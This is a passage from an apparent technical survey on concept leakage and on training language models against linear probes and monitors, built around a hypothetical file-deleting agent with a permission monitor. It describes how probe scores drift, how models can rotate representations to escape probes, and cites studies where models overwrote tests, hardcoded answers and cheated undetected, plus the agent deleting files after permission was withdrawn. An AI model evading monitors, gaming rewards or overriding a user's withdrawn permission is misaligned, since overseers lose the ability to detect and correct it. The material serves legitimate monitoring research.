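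Freezing a classifier stops the main objective from influencing its score, but doesn't remove all the information the score encodes beyond its label. In Margeloiu and colleagues' x-ray models, scores from joint training encoded far more of this information than scores from sequential training, so freezing still helps a good deal.

One remedy is to round each score to 0 or 1 before passing it on. *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models* (Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues, 2022) repeated the digit experiment and found that rounding lowered accuracy from 67.3% to 50.5%, essentially chance. But rounding also discards genuine uncertainty. In one of the paper's simulated datasets, the concept could not be determined for inputs with one of the two answers, so uncertainty about the concept was good evidence for that answer. Accuracy on that dataset fell from 99.7% with the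 full scores to 51.9% with rounded ones.

Lockhart and colleagues recovered most of the loss by running the concept predictor many times with randomly chosen neurons switched off, rounding each result and then averaging. This gave 95.2% accuracy on the dataset where uncertainty was informative and 50.2% on the digits. Averaging the unrounded scores did not work, and accuracy on the digits stayed at 64.9%.

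Rounding may not be enough for a model with many concepts. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes/no concepts captured more about the digit images than one might expect, because many crude measurements together can identify an input quite precisely.

### Measuring leakage

Ragkousis and Parbhoo (2024), in *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models*, define leakage with a quantity from information theory:

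I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

H(y | c) is the uncertainty about the answer y that remains once the true concept labels c are known. H(y | ĉ, c) is the uncertainty that remains once the model's scores ĉ are known too. The difference is the leakage, which is the information the scores add about the answer beyond the labels. In the example of the needed file, y is whether someone needs the file. The labels leave one bit of uncertainty about y and the scores remove all of it, so the leakage is one bit.

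Ragkousis and Parbhoo use decision trees to find where leakage occurs. They grow a tree that predicts the answer from the true yes/no concept labels. At the end of each branch, they split the remaining cases again using the model's scores for the concepts on that branch. If the new split separates the answers, the scores must contain information about the answer that the labels don't. The method shows which groups of cases leakage affects, not just how much there is overall.

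Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, estimate the same quantity with two classifiers. One predicts y from c, and the other predicts y from both c and ĉ. The estimate is the first classifier's average log loss on test data minus the second's. They checked the method on synthetic data where they could set the amount of leakage. The estimates mostly followed the true amount, but they depended on the kind of classifier. Boosted decision trees were the most reliable. Random forests often gave negative estimates, although the true quantity cannot be negative.

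This definition counts even honest uncertainty as leakage, because a perfectly calibrated score of 0.5 can reveal the answer in data like Lockhart and colleagues'. If the true concepts together determine the answer, H(y | c) is zero, so the measured leakage is also zero, whatever the scores contain.

One of Parisini and colleagues' examples falls into that second gap. The answer is "yes" if either of two concepts is present, so the two labels settle it completely. With a label weight of 0.01, joint training still turned the score for the first concept into something closer to a score for the answer. Parisini and colleagues detect this by examining one concept at a time:

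leakage of concept i = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y))

This measure is the difference between how much the score reveals about the answer and how much the true label reveals. Across eight dataset settings, its average over concepts had a correlation of 0.49 to 0.84 with the accuracy that models lost after correction. However, the difference can be zero even if the score has gained information about the answer that is unrelated to its concept, as long as it has lost an equal amount of information about the concept.

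A companion measure detects leakage between concepts by comparing how much information the scores share with one another to how much the true labels share. Parisini and colleagues found that this leakage is usually the smaller effect.

Both groups found that leakage falls as the label weight λ rises, although Makonnen and colleagues' evidence is one preliminary experiment. Parisini and colleagues also found that leakage settled at a minimum above zero, and that with λ above about 10 the models often learned the task badly or leaked more. Raising λ reduced leakage less when the scores were logits, as one would expect if logits make small differences easier to use.

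*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (Park, November 2026) tests for leakage by shuffling the concept labels. Each image gets the full set of concept labels from another image chosen at random, and the model is retrained from scratch. The labels keep their overall frequencies and combinations but contain no information about the images. A model that answers through the meaning of its concepts should drop to chance accuracy, which is 1% on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 categories.

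| Model | Accuracy with true labels | Accuracy with shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Latent-class model (Park's own) | 65.5% | 1.0% |
| Hard model | 62.0% | 1.0% |
| Stochastic model | 64.3% | 5.0% |
| Label-free model | 64.8% | 65.3% |

The hard model is trained with a task loss but passes only 0s and 1s to the answer predictor. Its performance dropped to chance, which suggests that limiting what the predictor receives can prevent most leakage even under joint training. The stochastic model, which also learns how concepts vary together, leaked slightly.

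The label-free model did just as well with meaningless concepts as with real ones. Its concept layer learned to match similarity scores from CLIP, a model that compares images with text, and never trained on the task loss. The answer predictor then used the layer's 892 continuous scores. The result repeats the digit experiment on a much larger scale, since 892 numbers computed from a good image representation can identify an image whatever the numbers are called.

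Park did not include a jointly trained model that passes on probabilities, so the table does not show how much joint training adds. The test also measures how much unrelated information a design can carry after retraining, which may differ from how much leaks in the deployed model.

### The case for allowing some leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that trying to eliminate leakage is a mistake. Lists of concepts are almost always incomplete, because experts can't foresee or label everything a task requires, so a model without leakage has to be inaccurate. Espinosa Zarlenga trained models to identify birds using only 22 of the 112 concepts. An independently trained model identified 47.6% of the birds. A model with 500 unlabelled numbers beside its concept scores identified 73.3%, and its concept scores were about as accurate,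 with an AUROC of 0.937 against the independent model's 0.939.

Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if the extra information sits in a separate part of the representation that corrections leave alone. Training does not automatically produce this separation, and some of the leaky models almost stopped responding to corrections when concepts were missing. The remedy is to fill in the true values of all the concepts during training and add a loss term that penalizes wrong answers in that condition. When this term was weighted heavily, models that had ignored corrections began to use them.

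With the extra term, the model with 500 extra numbers also relied on its concepts much as the independent model did. On average, 4.3 of the five most important inputs for each species were the same in both models, compared with only about two without the term.

*Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) treats leakage of extra information about the answer as acceptable if engineers control it well, but leakage of information about other concepts into a concept's score as always undesirable. A monitor would have the second kind of leakage if, for example, its permission score also rose when the user sounded angry.

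Espinosa Zarlenga's argument is persuasive for a model whose main purpose is to give correct answers. For monitors, it supports the narrower conclusion that a component needing extra information should get it through a separate channel, so that the monitor's score doesn't have to carry it. It is less certain that a separate channel keeps that information out of the score. Mahinpei and colleagues added a spare score and the information still got in, although they trained without the extra loss term. Espinosa Zarlenga's evidence that the concept scores stayed intact is mainly the scores' AUROC, and a score can have a perfect AUROC while carrying a full bit of unrelated information.

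### Gates without labels of their own

Some systems include a named gate that is trained without labels, so λ is zero. The main objective alone then determines how the gate behaves, and the name describes only what the designers hoped the gate would do.

A selector, for example, picks the parts of an input that matter, such as a few words of a film review, and a classifier has to judge the review from those words alone. Designers present the selected words as the explanation for the judgement. But if both networks train together on the classifier's accuracy, they can develop a code in which the choice of words signals the verdict. The selector might pick "the" from every positive review and "a" from every negative one. The classifier would then be right every time, but the words it received would explain nothing. Even one selected word can carry such a code, because picking one of 100 words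 can convey more than six bits and a positive or negative verdict takes only one.

In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) show that popular methods for training a selector and a predictor together allow the selection to encode the prediction. Their check, EVAL-X, uses a separate predictor that estimates the answer from any subset of the input and has not learned the selector's code. If the selection contains only the word "the", this predictor can do little better than guess, which shows that the selection is uninformative. Their alternative method, REAL-X, builds the same kind of predictor into training, so that the selector is not rewarded for encoding the prediction. They report advantages for REAL-X in numerical tests and in an evaluation by radiologists.

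A reject head lets a classifier decline a case, usually for a fixed penalty k. If the head declines with probability g and the classifier's loss on the case is ℓ, the formula for the deletion gate applies, with a task pull of Δ = ℓ − k. Without labels, the head learns to decline when ℓ is greater than k. Its output therefore measures whether declining gives this classifier a lower loss than answering at the current value of k, although designers might call it "uncertainty" or "risk". Changing k changes the head's target even though the inputs are just as risky as before.

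Joint training can also make rejections self-reinforcing. The classifier's loss counts only to the extent that the head accepts a case, so its gradient on each case is multiplied by 1 − g, where g is the weight the head gives to declining. Suppose that early in training a group of cases has a loss of 0.6 and the penalty for declining is 0.5. The head begins to decline them, and once g reaches 0.95 the classifier learns from them at a twentieth of the normal rate. Further training might have brought the loss down to 0.1, but the classifier may never get that far, and the head continues to decline cases that the system could have learned to handle.

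The file agent could have a gate of this kind. Suppose engineers call the gate a permission monitor but train it only on task completion, with a small penalty each time it stops to ask the user. The gate would learn to ask when asking helps complete the task enough to outweigh the penalty. Those might also be the cases where the user has revoked permission, if users' complaints affect the loss, but nothing in the training would ensure it.

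### From concept models to language-model monitors

These measurements come from photographs, x-rays, digits, simulated data and a cooking game. In joint training, the task loss usually updates the whole concept predictor, including the layers that process the image. The closest equivalent in a language model is therefore training both the probe and the underlying model on the main loss.

The most important difference is that the answer predictor in a bottleneck model receives only the concept scores. Those scores have to carry every fact the task requires, so training strongly encourages leakage. The later layers of a language model usually still have access to the activations. If the file agent needs to know whether someone will want a file tomorrow, it can generally get this from the conversation without the permission score. Joint training therefore probably puts much less pressure on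 that score to encode extra facts than it did on the concept scores in Koh's or Mahinpei's models. Some pressure from the task remains, because the gate controls the deletion whatever else the agent knows.

The form of the gate also affects how much information about the score gets through. An external gate with a fixed threshold passes on one bit per action, so scores of 0.99 and 0.999 have the same effect. A gate layer inside the network multiplies an action's signal by 1 − g, where g is the score, so it lets through 1% of the signal at 0.99 and 0.1% at 0.999. Later layers could learn to use that difference.

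Engineers who fit a probe to a frozen model avoid the task pull, but the result of the digit experiment probably applies to their probe too. A linear probe's score depends only on the activations' position along the direction w, so anything else that varies along w also changes the score. This extra information has little effect when a gate compares the score with a threshold. It matters more if engineers later train another component on the raw score, because that component can learn to use the information, as the network that identified odd digits did. A single score can carry only a little extra information, whereas the hundreds of scores in Park's label-free model carried almost everything.

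Espinosa Zarlenga draws a connection to language models through sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into many features, each meant to respond to one concept. Researchers can steer a model by turning a feature up or down, and this works best if only that feature contains information about the concept.

When a monitor's score controls an external gate, an operator can block a deletion by setting the score to 1, whatever else the score had encoded. In a jointly trained network, the layers after the gate learned only from scores the monitor produced, so the operator can't assume they will treat a forced 1 as "permission revoked". Parisini and colleagues' leakiest model lost two-thirds of its accuracy when true values replaced its predicted scores. Engineers could reduce this risk by sometimes substituting the true label for the score during training, much as Espinosa Zarlenga's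 extra loss term does.

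## How a model changes when it is trained on a probe's score

Freezing a probe stops the main objective from changing the probe's weights, but the probe's score still depends on the activations of a model that is being trained. The file agent may learn to stop making forbidden deletions, or it may only learn to make them with a lower permission score. Which of these it learns depends partly on how the score is used in training.

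### Gradients through a fixed probe

The most direct method is to add the probe's score to the loss, as Wehner and Fritz did by adding the toxicity penalty c · p(h) to the language-modelling loss L_LM. Minimizing this penalty moves the activations h in the direction opposite to the probe's weights w.

The change in activations can be small. To lower the probe's score from 0.9 to 0.1, training only has to reduce w · h + b from about 2.2 to about −2.2. It can do this by moving h in a single direction, out of around a thousand at each layer of even a small language model.

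Changing the model's behaviour can increase the loss much more than moving its activations along w. Wehner and Fritz's training text consisted entirely of toxic comments, so a model that became worse at producing toxic text would also predict those comments worse, which would raise L_LM. Moving the activations along w need not raise L_LM if later layers compensate for the move.

The simplest such change lowers w · h by the same amount for every input. If the amount is 2, scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 become 0.55, 0.17 and 0.03. The scores stay in the same order, as they do under a constant task pull, but a gate with a threshold of 0.5 now misses the second case. The model can also change more thoroughly. *The Story So Far*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, considers punishing a model for using a concept such as race, in the hope of getting a hiring system that ignores it. The essay points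 out that the model can escape a linear probe by rotating the concept to a different direction or spreading it over many directions.

Wehner and Fritz tested how much of this happens in practice, using a version of Gemma-3-1B without alignment training because the instruction-tuned version rarely wrote toxic replies. They fitted each probe to the activations from 500 replies, using labels from a separate text classifier. Then they fine-tuned the model on 10,000 toxic comments with no probe in the loss, one probe, or ten probes that took turns.

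Afterwards they tested the probes used in training, two probes held out of training, and two new probes fitted to the trained model's activations. The table also includes their second experiment, in which a probe or a text classifier ranked the model's answers for preference training.

| Training | Toxic replies | AUROC, probes used in training | AUROC, held-out probes | AUROC, refitted probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
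| Fine-tuning, no probe in the loss | 38% | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Fine-tuning, one probe | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Fine-tuning, ten probes | 35% | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |
| Preferences from text classifier | 11% | – | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| Preferences from one probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Preferences from ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |

Fine-tuning through the probes lowered their AUROC to between 0.942 and 0.958, compared with 0.974 after the same fine-tuning without a probe penalty. Refitted probes reached 0.957 to 0.973, so a linear probe could still detect toxicity in the activations, though along a slightly different direction. Wehner and Fritz suspect that training mostly lowered all the scores together without changing their order, in which case a lower threshold would restore much of the accuracy. A gate that kept its old threshold may therefore have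 lost more accuracy than the drop in AUROC suggests.

The penalty also had little effect on behaviour. The original model gave toxic replies to 22% of the 100 test prompts. Ordinary fine-tuning raised this to 38%, and fine-tuning with the penalty raised it to 35%, a difference of three replies. In a separate comparison of penalty weights from 1 to 1,000, the rate ranged from 32% to 42%, compared with 40% without a penalty, and larger weights did not consistently lower it. The probes kept working under a penalty that hardly changed the model's behaviour, so this result is little evidence of whether they would keep working under one that changed it substantially.

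### Probes that only rank examples

In the preference experiment, the probe had finished its work before training began, by picking a chosen answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻ for each prompt. The loss for each pair was

−log σ(β · log[π(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁺)] − β · log[π(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁻)])

Here π is the probability the trained model assigns to an answer, π_ref is the probability the original model assigns to it, and β is a constant. The formula contains only probabilities of text, so training cannot lower this loss by moving the activations along w unless the move also changes what the model is likely to write.

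This training reduced toxic replies from 23% to about 15%, and the held-out probes had an AUROC of 0.938 to 0.994. Their AUROC was 0.866 when the text classifier chose the preferred answers. Wehner and Fritz suggest that a model has to preserve the features that a probe detects in order to tell chosen answers from rejected ones. This explanation seems incomplete, because a model trained on the text classifier's preferences also has to tell toxic answers from harmless ones.

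Part of the gap may be due to chance or to a shortage of toxic examples. Training on the classifier's preferences produced the fewest toxic replies, which left fewer examples for fitting and testing probes. On a test set of 100 replies, 11 of them toxic, an AUROC of 0.87 would have a standard error of about 0.07, enough to account for the difference from 0.938. Wehner and Fritz ran each condition once and describe the results as noisy. They also could not tell whether the model had stopped producing toxic thoughts or still represented them internally while writing harmless text.

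### What a policy gradient leaves out

In reinforcement learning, the score usually enters as part of a reward. Write π(y) for the probability that the model produces an attempt y, r(y) for the task reward and g(y) for the probe's score. Training tries to increase the expected total reward,

J = Σ π(y) · [r(y) − c · g(y)]

where the sum covers all possible attempts. If the probe uses the activations of the model in training, then both π(y) and g(y) depend on the model's weights. Since ∇π = π · ∇log π, the exact gradient is

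∇J = E[(r(y) − c · g(y)) · ∇log π(y)] − c · E[∇g(y)]

The first term makes attempts with high total reward more likely. The second changes the model's activations so that any given attempt receives a lower score. This second term is the same kind of gradient that Wehner and Fritz passed through their probe.

The policy-gradient methods now commonly used for language models calculate only the first term. They treat the reward for each attempt as a fixed number, like the result of a software test. The probe's score therefore affects how strongly training reinforces an attempt's text, but no gradient passes through the probe.

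The omission matters because a model can change its internal directions without changing its outputs. Suppose two of the file agent's activations are (3, 0) when the user has revoked permission and (−3, 0) when permission stands. A probe with weights (1, 0) scores these cases at 0.95 and 0.05. Now rotate the activations by a quarter turn, to (0, 3) and (0, −3), and change the next layer's weights to undo the rotation. In general, if the activations change from h to Qh, and every matrix W that uses them changes to WQ⁻¹, then

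WQ⁻¹ · Qh = Wh

and all later calculations give the same results. The agent writes the same commands with the same probabilities, but the old probe now gives both cases a score of 0.5. A new probe with weights (0, 1) would separate them perfectly.

This change leaves log π(y) the same for every attempt, so the first term of the gradient does not push the weights towards it, however large the penalty is. The second term can, because the change does alter the score. By this argument, putting the score in the reward removes the direct pressure on a model to hide what it represents.

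### The objection from selection

Critics reply that reinforcement learning is designed to optimise objectives that have no usable gradient, so it will still find high-reward text, including text that breaks the rules but gets a low score from the probe.

Suppose the file agent makes four attempts at a task after the user has withdrawn permission. In two, it stops deleting and earns 0.4 for a partly tidied folder. In the third, it deletes everything, earning 1 for the task but losing 1 to the probe's penalty, for a total of 0. In the fourth, it also deletes everything, but the probe doesn't detect it, so it keeps the full reward of 1. The average reward is 0.45. Common methods reinforce attempts that score above the average and discourage the rest, so in this group they reinforce only the undetected deletion.

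Such attempts may be rare at first, but a long training run can still include several. If one attempt in 10,000 breaks the rules and escapes the probe, a run of 400 steps with 256 attempts each, the size of Wong and colleagues' coding runs, would contain about ten. Reinforcement can also quickly make a rare behaviour common. In *Steering RL Training* (2025), an earlier benchmark by Wong, Engels and Nanda, Qwen3-4B overwrote its tests, or tried to, in 0.09% of answers before training. After 80 to 100 training steps with no monitor, cheating answers outnumbered correct ones.

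Defenders of the argument accept that the text can change in this way. They argue that all the attempts in one training step come from the same weights, so training compares different texts under one internal encoding and never two encodings of the same text. Any change in the encoding should then be a side effect of learning to write differently. If so, the probe should fail mainly because the model has learned to write text that the probe would have misjudged before training, and a person reading the text might still notice the problem.

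The critics' remaining point is that a model's activations produce its text, so training cannot alter one without altering the other. The equations do not determine how large this side effect is. Researchers have successfully trained models to escape probes, but it is still an open question how often models learn to do so during ordinary training, which has a different goal.

### Probe penalties in the reward

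An early test applied pressure to the text alone. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, wanted to correct a reward model, a network that scores answers according to learned human preferences. Such models often reward sycophancy, which here means giving a poem more praise when the user has said they like it. They fitted a linear probe for sycophancy to the reward model's activations and subtracted its score S from the original reward R:

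R_new = R − c · S

They chose c so that differences in the penalty were typically about three-quarters as large as differences in the original reward. For each of 300 poems, a separate language model wrote up to 32 replies, and they kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more replies made the feedback more sycophantic under the original reward but less sycophantic under the new one.

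Papadatos and Freedman selected replies without training any language model on them. The activations of the reward model and of the model that wrote the replies therefore couldn't change, and selection could exploit the probe's errors only if they appeared among 32 ordinary replies. The result supports using probes to choose between answers, but they didn't test what happens to a probe when a model trains on its score.

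*Steering RL Training* trained Qwen3-4B on a probe's score, in a version of the coding task where the model could overwrite its tests. Without any intervention, the trained models cheated on 79% of evaluation problems. The researchers then fitted a probe to examples of cheating and honest answers. Whenever the probe flagged an answer, they subtracted a penalty equal to the reward for a correct solution.

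The penalty brought cheating down to 0% in all three runs, although the probe was right only about 80% of the time during training. For comparison, Wong, Engels and Nanda simulated a monitor with 90% accuracy by flipping one in ten of the true labels at random. Cheating then averaged 15%, because the model learned to cheat in one of the three runs. They suggested that the probe might be detecting some precursor of cheating. With only three runs in each condition, though, a single run accounts for the whole difference.

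Across the benchmark's different monitors, accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points between the start and end of training in the runs where cheating took hold, while in the other runs it fell slightly or rose.

The later paper by Wong and colleagues used ten runs per condition and found the opposite ranking. Monitors with random errors, at 70% or 90% accuracy, did as well as or better than real monitors that had been at least as accurate before training. Random errors have no pattern for a model to learn, whereas a real probe tends to repeat the same mistakes.

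The models were under pressure to cheat partly because the problems were hard. A correct solution earned 3 points, code that ran earned 0.5, and a flagged answer lost 3. Against a 90% accurate monitor with random errors, cheating earned 0.8 points on average, and honest attempts earned about 1.25 if the model solved 35% of the problems. Before training, the model could solve 20%, and at that rate honest attempts would also earn 0.8. Without a monitor, all ten runs on these problems ended in cheating, compared with 60% of runs on an easier set. The pressure on a probe therefore depends partly on how well the model can do without cheating.

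### Activations that shifted anyway

Wong and colleagues also tested the prediction that a penalty in the reward would not change how the model encodes a property. They used the probe to score the same answers twice, once with activations from the trained model and once with activations from the original. The difference between the two scores measures representation drift, a change in the model's encoding. It would be zero if the model had only learned to write differently.

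The study's main probe detected deception in general and was fitted to data unrelated to the coding task. After the model was trained against the probe's penalty, the probe gave the model's answers a score that was 0.24 lower on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, when applied to the trained model's activations than when applied to the original model's activations for the same answers. The model also ended up cheating in most of these runs.

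A second probe, fitted to cheating answers from three earlier training runs, was much better at preventing cheating. Repeating those runs with this probe's penalty produced no cheating and no drift. In seven new runs, which presented the problems in a different order, the probe still suppressed cheating, but its scores drifted by −0.32. A penalty can thus improve a model's behaviour while making the probe a less reliable measure of it, and checking only for cheating would miss the second effect.

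The drift was concentrated around layer 22 of 36, which supplied the probe's input. A probe for the same property at layer 18 also drifted, one at layer 9 did not, and scores at layers 27 and 35 rose slightly. This pattern suggests that the penalty caused the drift. However, Wong and colleagues penalised only layer 22 in this comparison, and that layer might change most during any training on the task. There is stronger evidence that the penalty was the cause: no drift occurred when they dropped flagged answers instead of penalising them. Some of those runs still ended in cheating, so learning to cheat was not enough to cause drift.

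Larger penalties reduced cheating but increased drift. When the penalty was proportional to the probe's score and had twice the weight of a correct solution, 40% of the runs collapsed into writing only wrong answers, such as a function that returned its input. The average drift in runs that collapsed under probe penalties was −0.62. The general deception probe had been flagging many honest answers, and these trivial programs received more reward than serious attempts that it flagged.

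None of this contradicts the derivation, which excludes only direct pressure through the probe. The encoding may still change because text and activations depend on the same weights. If low-scoring activations tend to produce a certain style of answer, making that style more likely may also make those activations more common, even behind answers whose wording hasn't changed. The experiment does not establish this mechanism, but it shows that leaving out the probe's gradient is not enough to keep a model's encoding stable.

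### Drift without a probe

A model's encoding can also change when no probe is used in training. Taufeeque and colleagues (2026), whose measure of drift Wong and colleagues adopted, studied a programming task in which the model could see the test case used to grade its code. Because of a penalty on length, the model earned the most reward by hardcoding, or writing the expected answer directly into the code. The models learned to do this during ordinary reinforcement learning.

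Before training, general deception probes separated hardcoded answers from honest ones with an AUROC of about 0.99. After training, their AUROC was between 0.38 and 0.66. At the lower end, the probes gave hardcoded answers lower scores than honest ones more often than not. A new probe fitted to examples from this task still reached 1.00. The activations therefore still encoded whether an answer was hardcoded, but no longer along the direction associated with deception in general.

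The models' stated opinions changed too. The share of their responses that endorsed hardcoding rose from 10–40% before training to 45–65% after. The old probes may therefore have been detecting whether the model represented an answer as deceptive, rather than whether the answer was deceptive. Similarly, if ordinary training rewards the file agent for finishing tasks despite an earlier "stop", it may come to represent deleting files after a "stop" as permitted. The permission score would then fall even if training never penalized it.

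Adding a probe penalty apparently caused drift in Wong and colleagues' experiments but did not increase it in Taufeeque and colleagues'. The results may differ because honest solutions were harder to find in one set of experiments than in the other. On Wong and colleagues' hard problems, the model could often gain more reward by getting past the probe than by trying to solve the problem. This explanation is a guess, because the two groups also used different probes and training setups. Measuring how a penalty affects a probe requires a comparison with the same training run without the penalty.

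### One probe in several roles

In *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, a student project at Stanford, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) compared several ways of using the same kind of probe. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines three or four given numbers to reach a target. A simple program can check every answer exactly. After the model had been trained for 100 steps on that program's verdicts, a linear probe could predict from the model's activations whether its answer would be correct, with an AUROC of 0.98.

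The probe was useful when its score was only read, not used for training. Picking the highest-scoring of 16 answers raised accuracy from 55% to 67%. When the model answered only the half of cases with the highest scores, it was right 98% of the time.

The model was then trained with the probe's score as its only reward, without passing gradients through the probe. Over 100 steps, the average score rose from 0.45 to 0.99 while accuracy fell from 57% to 32%. The score and accuracy stayed fairly close for about the first 30 steps, so a short trial would have looked safe. In a second run, which began from a less trained model, the score rose and accuracy fell almost from the start.

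The model's wording accounts for much of this failure. Yeung and Ramaswamy counted seven kinds of stock phrasing, such as "step by step" and "therefore". Before training on the probe, 15% of the better model's attempts contained at least three of them, and such phrasing was moderately correlated with correct answers (0.32). By the end of the second run, every attempt did, and the correlation had fallen to 0.03. The model wrote in the style of a correct solution but broke the rules of the puzzle, for instance by using a number twice.

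Yeung and Ramaswamy also added the probe's direction to the model's activations as it wrote, and compared the effect on accuracy with that of a random direction. Before the probe was used as a reward, there was no clear difference. Afterwards, at one of three strengths, accuracy was 8 percentage points higher with the probe's direction than with the random one. They conclude that training turned a direction that only predicted correctness into one that partly controlled it.

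The evidence for that conclusion is weak. The test used about 100 partial solutions, so the difference is only about one and a half standard errors. Most of the difference also came from the random direction, which reduced accuracy from 24% to 17%, while the probe's direction raised accuracy by less than 2 points.

They tried two milder uses of the probe during training. In one, they multiplied the probe's score by the checking program's mark, which is 1 for a correct answer and at most 0.1 for a wrong one. In the other, they used the probe to pick four of every eight attempts for training, and the reward came only from the checking program. The table gives the accuracy of each model's first answer.

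| Use of the probe in training | Accuracy without it | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|
| Only reward, from the better model | 55.0% | 23.6% |
| Only reward, from the less trained model | 29.0% | 7.3% |
| Multiplied by the program's mark | 58.3% | 61.1% |
| Choosing which attempts to train on | 58.3% | 59.8% |

Neither of the small gains in the last two rows was statistically significant when Yeung and Ramaswamy counted one attempt per problem. But choosing attempts clearly changed the model's style, cutting the average number of answers it gave per attempt from 1.83 to 0.91.

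They also propose using the probe to set a baseline, a number that training subtracts from the reward to make its updates less noisy. The baseline b for one attempt would be the average probe score of the other attempts at the same problem. Since b does not depend on the attempt itself, its expected contribution to the gradient is

E[b · ∇log π(y)] = b · ∇Σπ(y) = b · ∇1 = 0

On average, the probe would then not affect which behaviour training favours. Yeung and Ramaswamy wrote the code for this method but did not compare it with ordinary training.

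They interpret the results as showing that a probe becomes less safe the more it influences training. However, all their milder methods also kept the exact checking program in the reward, and the runs that failed had removed it, so the comparison cannot separate the benefit of limiting the probe from the benefit of having a reliable check. For the file agent, a program can easily confirm that a folder is tidy, but a person usually has to determine whether the user had withdrawn permission. Even if the permission score were multiplied by a tidiness score, the agent could still earn its reward with a forbidden deletion that the probe had missed.

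## Penalties that anchor the monitor or the model

When no program can check a property exactly, engineers can add an anchoring penalty, which is a loss term that grows as the monitor, or the model it reads, moves away from a reference they trust. The label loss in the formula for the distorted score is one example, with the labels as the trusted reference.

In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) first state their goal as a constraint, minimising the task loss while keeping some violation below a tolerance ε. In training they replace the constraint with a penalty of weight λ, and they note that a finite λ may not enforce the constraint exactly. For a monitor, since g(1 − g) is never more than 1/4, the formula implies that the score is off by at most |Δ|/(4λ). A label weight of 5 is therefore enough to keep the score within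 0.05 of the truth against a pull of 1, provided that labels and main-task data cover each kind of case equally.

The table lists five anchors. Here q is a trusted monitor's score, w₀ is the monitor's original weights, and π and π₀ are the output probabilities of the trained and original models.

| Anchor | Term added to the loss | What it holds in place | What it leaves free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh labels | λ · cross-entropy with new labels | Scores on the kinds of case people label | Scores on all other kinds |
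| Trusted scores | μ · cross-entropy with q | Scores wherever q is available | Any errors already in q |
| Weight penalty | (ν/2) · ‖w − w₀‖² | The monitor's weights | Scores, if the activations change |
| KL penalty | β · KL(π ‖ π₀) | The model's output probabilities | Activations that produce the same text |
| One-sided penalty | μ · max(0, q − g) | A soft floor under the score | Overestimated risk |

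### Fresh labels

Labels constrain a monitor less as they age, because the agent in training starts to take actions that the original examples don't cover. For those actions, little counteracts the main objective. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) illustrates the problem with a reward model fitted to 10,000 recorded attempts at a task. As the agent trained against it, the reward model's scores on validation data kept rising, while the agent's success rate peaked and then fell. Fitting several reward models to separate parts of the data did not help, because all their scores rose.

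The obvious remedy is to keep labelling the current model's behaviour. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes PRIME, a method that does this for problems with checkable answers. After each batch of attempts, PRIME updates its reward model with a cross-entropy loss against the checker's results on those attempts. If the main loss also updates a monitor, such fresh labels keep the label share l close to the main-task share t. The effective pull then stays near Δ/λ but doesn't disappear.

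Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Cooper*, train a reward model alongside a model that solves mathematics problems. For each problem, they take one of the model's own solutions that a rule-based checker accepts, and have a second language model turn it into a wrong one. The reward model R then minimises

−log σ(R(right) − R(wrong))

In a preliminary test, 345 of the 360 answers the checker accepted were correct, but it missed 204 of the 549 correct answers. Hong and colleagues report that their method reduced reward hacking and raised average accuracy by 0.54% on a small Qwen model.

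This loss would be a weak anchor for a gate. Adding the same constant to every score leaves the loss unchanged, so it preserves the ranking of answers but not their calibration, and a fixed threshold could stop working. The wrong solutions also come from the second model, so the reward model may never be trained on labels for the mistakes that the trained model has learned to get past it. To label such mistakes for the file agent, someone would have to read the agent's own recent deletions, including those the monitor scored as permitted.

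### A trusted monitor's scores

People can label only a small share of an agent's actions, but an earlier monitor can score all of them. To use its score q as an anchor, engineers add a second cross-entropy term with weight μ:

μ[−q ln g − (1 − q) ln(1 − g)]

This has the same form as the label loss, with q in place of the true probability p. The two terms add up to a single cross-entropy of weight λ + μ towards a blended target:

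p̄ = (λp + μq) / (λ + μ)

The score therefore settles where

g − p̄ = (Δ / (λ + μ)) · g(1 − g)

The penalty shrinks the effect of the pull, Δ, from Δ/λ to Δ/(λ + μ), but it also moves the target from the truth towards the reference. The next table shows both changes for a deletion that is 90% likely to be forbidden, with λ = 1. The first two columns of scores use Δ = −5.

| Weight μ | Accurate reference (q = 0.9) | Wrong reference (q = 0.3) | Wrong reference, no pull |
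|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.68 | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| 49 | 0.89 | 0.29 | 0.31 |

A large μ almost removes the distortion when the reference is accurate, but only moves the score from 0.18 towards 0.3 when the reference is wrong. The anchor can also do harm by itself. In the last column, labels alone would give the correct score of 0.9, but a reference weight of 4 lowers it to 0.42.

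The reference has most influence where labels are scarce. Engineers can apply the penalty to all the main-task data, so it acts on a kind of case in proportion to t, and the effective pull becomes

Δt / (λl + μt)

Mid-task withdrawals of permission made up 20% of the agent's training but 2% of the labels. For these conversations, a reference penalty with μ = λ weakens the effective pull from −1 to about −0.09, but the reference then supplies 91% of the blended target. If the earlier monitor used as the reference learned from the same labels, it probably judges these cases worst.

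The form of the penalty also affects how far the score can fall. If engineers use the squared difference μ(g − q)² instead, the score in a region with no labels settles at q + Δ/(2μ), and a negative pull of size 2μq or more pushes it to zero. The cross-entropy penalty grows without limit as the score approaches zero, so the score can become very small but never reaches zero.

### The monitor's weights

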